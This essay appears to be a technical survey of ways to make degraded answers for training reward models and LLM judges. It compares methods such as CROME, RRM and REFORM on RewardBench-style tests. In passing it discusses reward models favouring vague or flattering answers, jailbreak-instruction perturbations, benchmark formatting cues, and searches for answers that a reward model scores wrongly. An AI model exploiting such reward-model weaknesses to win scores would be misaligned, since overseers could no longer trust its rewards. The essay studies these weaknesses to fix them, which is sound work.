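Newer judges probably do better than these 2024 models, but missing facts are still a problem, as Fox and colleagues found when they tested judges on clinical notes in 2026.

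FBI is good for finding a judge's weak spots, but its overall miss rate doesn't predict how often a judge goes wrong on ordinary answers. That depends on the mixture:

miss rate on natural errors = sum over all kinds of (share of that kind × miss rate for that kind)

Scoring alone, GPT-4-Turbo missed 23% of the calculation errors and 85% of the false assumptions. If nine in ten natural errors were calculation errors and the rest false assumptions, it would miss 29% of them. With the shares reversed, it would miss 79%. FBI contains 100 spelling mistakes because its designers wanted to test spelling, and current chatbots rarely misspell words. (Even this formula assumes that a planted calculation error is as easy to spot as a natural one.)

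Whoever builds the training data chooses the mixture of flaws. To choose it sensibly, someone first has to sort a sample of natural errors by type, as Goyal and Durrett did. A hundred of the chatbot's answers would be enough to show whether it mostly invents facts or mostly miscalculates.

### Losses that are hard to plant

All five techniques work best when a flaw has a specific location in the answer, such as a wrong number or a missing sentence, but several kinds of flaws in real answers can't be located this way.

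#### Vagueness

A vague answer to the bulb question might be:

The cost depends on the bulb's power, how long it runs and the local price of electricity. More efficient lighting can lower it noticeably.

Both sentences are true, but the answer is nearly useless. No simple rule turns specific claims into general ones, and deletion usually leaves the remaining claims as specific as before. A language model can make the claims more general, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to make such pairs for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

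They used 100 questions about research on language technology, of which people had written 78. Questions like these call for detail, so a preference for vague answers is clearly a fault. They built each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answers the question normally.
2. It rewrites the answer to sound comprehensive by touching on many aspects without giving enough detail on any of them.
3. It rewrites the vague version to be concrete again, going deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length.

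The last two versions form the pair, as in the method of rewriting twice. Four reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time on average, and they disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half the pairs. Three commercial language models used as judges also favoured the vague answers more than people did.

The human ratings in this comparison are a little weak as evidence. The questions needed expertise, so the researchers rated the answers themselves, and they could probably tell which version was meant to be vague.

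Layout may also explain part of the 61%. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example, the vague answer covers eight labelled topics, while the concrete one is ordinary prose. In their separate test of structure, models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. An answer that briefly covers many aspects tends to become a list, so it is hard to make an answer vaguer without changing its layout.

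They then made 1,000 training pairs by having GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answers in existing pairs to be vague. The label stays correct because the rejected answer was already the worse one, but the two answers differ in more than vagueness. After training, the reward models' preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points and their disagreement with people by about 23. Their average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

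This is a large improvement, but it was measured on answers made vague on purpose. Training and testing used the same instructions for making answers vague, so the reward models may have learned to spot GPT-4o's way of being vague on request. The result doesn't show whether they also got better at marking down a chatbot that is vague because it doesn't know the details.

#### Poor judgement about what matters

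A chatbot could answer the bulb question with the right cost and then recommend dusting the bulb, mentioning an LED only in passing. Dusting does help a little, so nothing in the answer is false, but it emphasizes the less useful advice.

A builder can produce this flaw by swapping the main tip with a minor one, but the label is then much less certain, because people with different needs will rank the tips differently. Fox and colleagues found that language models often disagree about which details matter, so the builder can't rely on them to settle the ranking either. FBI has a related weakness, since the judge could mention a problem in its written explanation and then leave it out of the score.

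#### Miscalibrated confidence

A degraded answer is supposed to sound as confident as the original. If it does, a reward model can't learn from the pair to penalise unwarranted certainty.

Deliberately changing how confident a claim sounds doesn't work well either. If a builder adds "certainly" to a claim and labels the result as worse, the label is wrong when the claim is certain. If most such pairs label the version with "certainly" as worse, the reward model learns to favour hedging, whether or not it is justified.

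A preference pair can't show miscalibration, because calibration is a property of a set of answers and a pair contains only two answers to one question. Suppose a chatbot says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, and 70 are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points, but the 70 right answers would each look fine on their own.

#### Errors spread over a long answer

Most degraded answers contain one flaw, and the good answer supposedly contains none. Long answers from real chatbots are seldom like that. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in 40 sentences is

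1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

In practice, a reward model often has to choose between an answer with one mistake and another with three, so it needs to find most of the mistakes and weigh them against each other. When mistakes have been planted in only one of the two answers, finding any one of them is enough.

A builder can plant three errors instead of one, but the errors models make are often connected. For example, a report may use a term in different senses on different pages, or draw a conclusion that an earlier section undermined. The closest categories in FBI are consistency and chronology. When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers, it missed 81% of the consistency flaws and 97% of the chronology flaws.

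#### A wrong approach carried out correctly

A chatbot might also forget that the bulb runs for only part of the day, and multiply its power by the number of days:

> The bulb uses 0.06 kW × 30 days = 1.8 kWh, which costs $0.36 at $0.20 per kWh.

An answer can use the wrong formula but multiply correctly, leaving slightly suspicious units as the only clue. A rule can imitate simple cases of this. FBI's wrong formulas include replacing πr² with 2πr, and GPT-4-Turbo missed 22% of the flaws in that category when it scored each answer on its own. But the person or language model planting the flaw has to think of the wrong approach first, and few people would have thought of planting a false belief about how Python rounds 14.5.

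A model that tries to answer correctly and fails supplies such approaches without anyone having to think of them. So where a program can check the result, sampling several answers and keeping the failures, as Liu and colleagues did for maths and code, is a better source than any of the five techniques. For advice, essays and most other open-ended answers, no program can pick out the failures, so a person or a judge model has to find them.

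## What reward models gain from degraded answers

Even if a technique produces correct labels, matched styles and realistic flaws, the resulting reward model may be no better than one trained using a cheaper technique. Testing this requires training two reward models that differ only in the technique used to make the worse answers.

Wang and colleagues compared two judges that used the same reasoning instructions. The one trained on answers to a changed instruction scored 83.8 on RewardBench, and the one trained on answers that a model was asked to make bad scored 80.7. The untrained starting model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 75.4, so asking for bad answers gave nearly two thirds of the improvement that changing the instruction did.

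### How much a three-point difference means

The comparison tested only one prompt for bad answers, so it doesn't show how well prompted corruption works in general. A method like CROME's, which damages one named quality of a good answer, might have done better. The experiment also didn't control for style, so the requested bad answers may have been easier to spot by their length or tone.

The paper reports a single score for each technique, and its other results suggest that such scores are noisy. When Wang and colleagues mixed changed-instruction pairs with human-rated pairs in five ratios, the scores ranged from 83.3 to 85.8 with no clear pattern. A 3.1-point gap is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

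Choices other than the technique for making worse answers mattered just as much. With the same technique, the score fell from 83.9 to 80.0 when Llama instead of Mixtral judged Mixtral's answers for the first round of training, mostly because of a 13-point drop on safety.

The source of the instructions also mattered. The table shows RewardBench scores after one round of training. Chat Hard contains trick questions, and Reasoning covers maths and code.

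| Source of the pairs | Why one answer counts as worse | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| School maths | Failed attempt | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Harmlessness data | People preferred the other | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| Coding instructions | Changed instruction | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Reasoning instructions | Changed instruction | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
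| HelpSteer2 | People rated it lower | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

Training on school maths, which has nothing to do with safety, raised the safety score by ten points. Part of every gain probably comes from practice at judging, regardless of which flaws the answers contain. The maths, harmlessness and coding pairs all led to overall scores of about 79.5, and the requested bad answers led to a score only about a point higher.

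Of the four sources, the maths pairs gave the largest reasoning gain over HelpSteer2. Their rejected solutions contained natural errors, so this gain supports sampling real failures wherever a program can check the result.

The same technique for making worse answers gave very different results with coding instructions than with reasoning instructions. For this judge, the choice of instructions mattered at least as much as whether the worse answers came from changing the instruction or from asking for a bad answer.

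### What five rounds of training added

Wang and colleagues repeated the process, using each new judge to write the judgements for the next round. After five rounds, the score reached 88.3. Between the first round and the fifth, Chat Hard rose from 69.0 to 84.2 and Safety from 85.7 to 91.5, but Reasoning fell from 82.6 to 81.0 and Chat from 98.3 to 96.6.

Reasoning was one of the categories that fell, even though all the training instructions were reasoning tasks. Changed-instruction pairs mainly teach a judge to check whether an answer fits the question. The judge improved most on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which closely resembles its training data. Most Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, including the *Neighbor* and *GPTInst* pairs, which are also changed-instruction pairs. In *OffsetBias*, Park and colleagues saw the same pattern when they left such pairs out of a judge's training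 data.

Repeated training on human ratings from HelpSteer2 reached 87.0 overall. The judge trained on manufactured pairs, without any human labels, scored slightly higher overall but at least four points lower on reasoning.

Gains outside RewardBench were smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that people have compared, the judge's agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 79.0% in the first round and was 78.9% after the fifth. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The final judge still had a position bias, scoring 85.5 on RewardBench when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second.

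These scores date from 2024, when the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct already scored 82.2 with no special training as a judge. Wu and colleagues report that leading reward models scored 95% or more on RewardBench by March 2025, so the 2024 scores are more useful for comparing techniques than for judging current performance.

### CROME's overall results

CROME gives a better idea of what edited answers add to ordinary preference data. Srivastava and colleagues took their original pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained both pairwise and Bradley-Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model compares two answers together to select one, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately.

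The table compares CROME with RRM, which borrows answers from other questions, and with a model trained only on the original pairs. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Plain | *RRM* | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Chat Hard only, Bradley-Terry | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
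| reWordBench, pairwise | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs, pairwise | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

The overall RewardBench scores varied by less than a point between runs, so noise can't explain CROME's lead. CROME gained nothing on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, but this is not necessarily a failure. A reward model that learns a habit from a dataset, such as favouring long answers, can still score well on new pairs from that dataset. A builder who tests only on held-out data from the original dataset could therefore miss CROME's benefit entirely.

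The size of the gain depended on several other choices:

- **The editor.** With Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, CROME scored 85.2 on RewardBench and 67.9 on reWordBench. It still beat *RRM*, but by much less.
- **The base model.** CROME's lead over *RRM* in the pairwise form was 5.3 points with Gemma-2-9B but only 1.1 with Qwen2.5-7B.
- **The original pairs.** Using 20,000 pairs from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, the plain model averaged 85.4 across the four RewardBench categories, *RRM* 88.6 and CROME 90.4. CROME's lead over *RRM* shrank to 1.8 points.

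With 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the plain model averaged 78.7. Switching to Skywork raised that average by 6.6 points, the same gain CROME produced on the full UltraFeedback dataset. A builder with poor preference data may gain as much by replacing it as by adding degraded answers.

The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain CROME's advantage. *RRM* scored 82.6 with 50% more data, and CROME still scored about 86 with a third less.

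### Which pairs helped with what

CROME's training data combines degraded answers, upgraded answers and tie pairs. Srivastava and colleagues compared versions with and without ties, and the category scores show that the edited pairs and the ties had different effects. The scores come from single runs of the pairwise model, and the third row adds the reported differences to *RRM*'s scores.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
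|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 98.2 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| *RRM* | 96.9 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 87.4 |
| Original, degraded and upgraded pairs | 97.2 | 65.0 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| The same, with unrelated-question ties | 97.5 | 72.7 | 87.0 | 94.6 |

Adding degraded and upgraded answers produced nearly all of the improvement in safety and reasoning but did little for Chat Hard. The ties that use unrelated questions improved Chat Hard by almost eight points and barely changed the other categories. *RRM*, whose extra pairs also use answers to other questions, improved Chat Hard too.

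This fits Wang and colleagues' results. Pairs that match an answer with the wrong question help a model judge relevance, while edits to an answer's content help it judge the quality of relevant answers.

Results on the newer *RewardBench 2* partly support this. On factual questions, CROME scored 65.3, compared with 58.7 for the plain model and 55.8 for *RRM*. On the Focus subset, which pairs questions with answers to rewritten prompts, *RRM* scored highest at 75.2, followed by CROME at 73.9 and the plain model at 58.6.

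But CROME came last of the three on two other subsets. It scored 61.8 on maths, against 63.9 for the plain model, and 31.9 on following precise instructions, against 33.8. So the large reasoning gain on the original RewardBench may not carry over to other maths questions.

RewardBench's maths pairs also have a design flaw. Wu and colleagues found that the correct solutions always put the final result in a typeset box, while the wrong ones put it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. CROME beat RRM by 24.5 points on the swapped versions, so its advantage in maths doesn't come only from recognising the box.

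CROME's results are good evidence for combining degraded and upgraded answers. They can't show how much the degraded answers contributed, because none of these versions used degraded answers without upgraded ones.

Srivastava and colleagues also argue theoretically that such edits should work. They assume that every attribute is either present or absent and that an edit reverses exactly one quality attribute. The error in the learned reward then depends mainly on the number of quality attributes and training pairs, and only logarithmically on the number of spurious features. They also assume that changing the content doesn't change the style, which is the weak point of the proof because real edits often change both.

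### What the robustness score measures

The changes in *reWordBench* are mostly harmless, and Wu and colleagues distinguish this kind of test from tests of sensitivity to changes in meaning. A good score therefore shows that harmless changes don't easily affect a model's ratings, but not that the model detects when an answer has lost something.

CROME's average lead over *RRM* on this test also depends heavily on a few of the 23 changes that Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed. In the pairwise run they plot, the average gain was 9.1 points and the median was 5.6. The gain was 28 to 51 points on three changes that add jailbreak instructions, which are meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Those three changes and the swapped maths formats account for nearly three quarters of the total gain.

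CROME did 31 points worse than RRM on a test that appends the wrong program to the right one after its final `return` statement, where the added code never runs. This may be because a model trained to spot damaged content also marks down bad code that has no effect.

Making a reward model more robust can lower its ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, without using degraded answers. On Chat Hard, its accuracy on altered pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but its accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the original pairs also fell in the other three categories. CROME, by contrast, did better on both the original and altered benchmarks.

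### From the reward model to the chatbot

A better benchmark score is useful only if the reward model also helps select better answers or train a model to write them. Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to generate several answers to each RewardBench prompt, used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer, and had GPT-4 compare the selected answers.

With 4 candidates, CROME's pick beat the plain reward model's 28% of the time and lost 14% of the time. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. In both cases, CROME won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its lead was wider with 32 candidates because there were fewer ties, probably as a result of the two reward models picking the same answer less often.

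CROME reduced compliance with harmful requests only modestly. With 2 candidate answers, the chosen answer complied 32.8% of the time under the plain reward model and 32.2% under CROME. With 32 candidates, the rates rose to 42.1% and 39.4%, so having more answers to choose from made the chatbot less safe under both models, though less so under CROME. The chosen answers refused about 6% of harmless requests under both models with 32 candidates.

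They also used the reward models to label data for training chatbots. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chatbot answers, CROME's chatbot had a length-corrected win rate of 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for *RRM*'s and 52.4% for the plain model's. Without the correction, *RRM*'s was slightly ahead, at 79.6% to 78.5%. CROME's chatbot gave answers less than 4% shorter than those from the plain model's chatbot.

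### How obvious the flaw should be

One reason to prefer subtle flaws is that, under the loss, a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the model. When the good answer leads by 4 points, the pair's weight in the update is about 0.018, so about 28 such pairs have the same weight as one undecided pair.

However, a subtle flaw also weakens the update, because the two answers are so alike. A toy model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that the reward model has a single feature, which measures how bad the LED advice is. If d is the size of the flaw and w is how strongly the model has learned to penalise it, then

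gap = w × d

size of update = d × (1 − σ(w × d))

The table uses invented sizes for three versions of the bulb answer:

| Flaw | Size (d) | Update before any learning (w = 0) | Update later (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An LED of about 11 watts" | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "An LED of about 45 watts" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| "An LED of about 600 watts" | 4 | 2.00 | 0.07 |

At first, the reward model doesn't penalise bad advice, so it learns the most from the most obvious flaw. Once it does penalise bad advice, it learns very little from the 600-watt answer and the most from the 45-watt answer. It never learns much from the 11-watt answer, whose label is also the most doubtful.

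When w is 1, the update is largest for a flaw of size 1.28, where the reward model gives the good answer a 78% chance of being better. CROME's filter drops degraded pairs once that chance reaches 80%, so in this toy model it removes almost exactly the pairs whose flaws are larger than the most useful size. But it doesn't remove pairs whose flaws are too small to teach the reward model anything.

Real reward models have thousands of features, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken seriously. But the calculation suggests that a builder should mix obvious and subtle flaws, or start with obvious ones and move to subtler ones, instead of making every flaw as subtle as possible.

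The training results above don't test this directly, because none of the comparisons varies only the severity of the flaw. The lower score for requested bad answers is consistent with their being too obvious, but style differences or random variation could also explain it. CROME prompts for substantial damage and then filters out easy pairs, so its success doesn't answer the question either.

A fairly simple experiment could show directly which severity of damage is most useful for training. A builder could damage the same 10,000 answers mildly, moderately and severely, have people check a sample of each set, train one reward model on each, and test all three models on natural errors.

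### Searching for answers the reward model gets wrong

Builders can also use the reward model to find difficult answers. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that looks for bad answers with high scores and good answers with low scores.

To make a bad answer, they first train a language model on preference pairs with the labels swapped, so that it learns to write what people would reject. As it writes, it proposes a few likely next tokens, and a program picks the one with the highest value of

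r(answer so far + token) + α × log(probability of token)

The first term favours text that the reward model scores highly, the second favours text to which the language model assigns high probability, and α sets the balance between them. To generate good answers, the method uses a normally trained language model and steers it towards a low reward score instead.

The method then compares each new answer with the opposite answer from the original pair and keeps it only if the reward model ranks the two wrongly. Every new pair therefore starts with a negative gap and a weight above 0.5.

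Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. On a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for *RRM*. (The increase is almost exactly two new pairs for each selected one, which would mean that the filter rejected hardly anything. The reported sizes may instead be upper limits.)

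They retrained the reward models on the larger datasets and tested them on answers with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspelled harmful words. On average, REFORM's accuracy dropped less than that of the ordinary model or *RRM*, though it did slightly worse with capital letters. On unaltered pairs, REFORM's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each test set had only 512 pairs, so these drops are about three and nine pairs and could easily be chance.

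These tests show that surface changes mislead the reward model less than before, but not that it got better at detecting a missing step or a false fact.

The search can also make a bad answer's label wrong, because steering the answer towards a higher score can improve it if the reward model is right about what makes an answer good. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check whether the answers were still bad. Their search clearly beat random edits and prompts that named an attribute to change when producing good answers with low scores, but those simpler methods worked about as well for bad answers with high scores.
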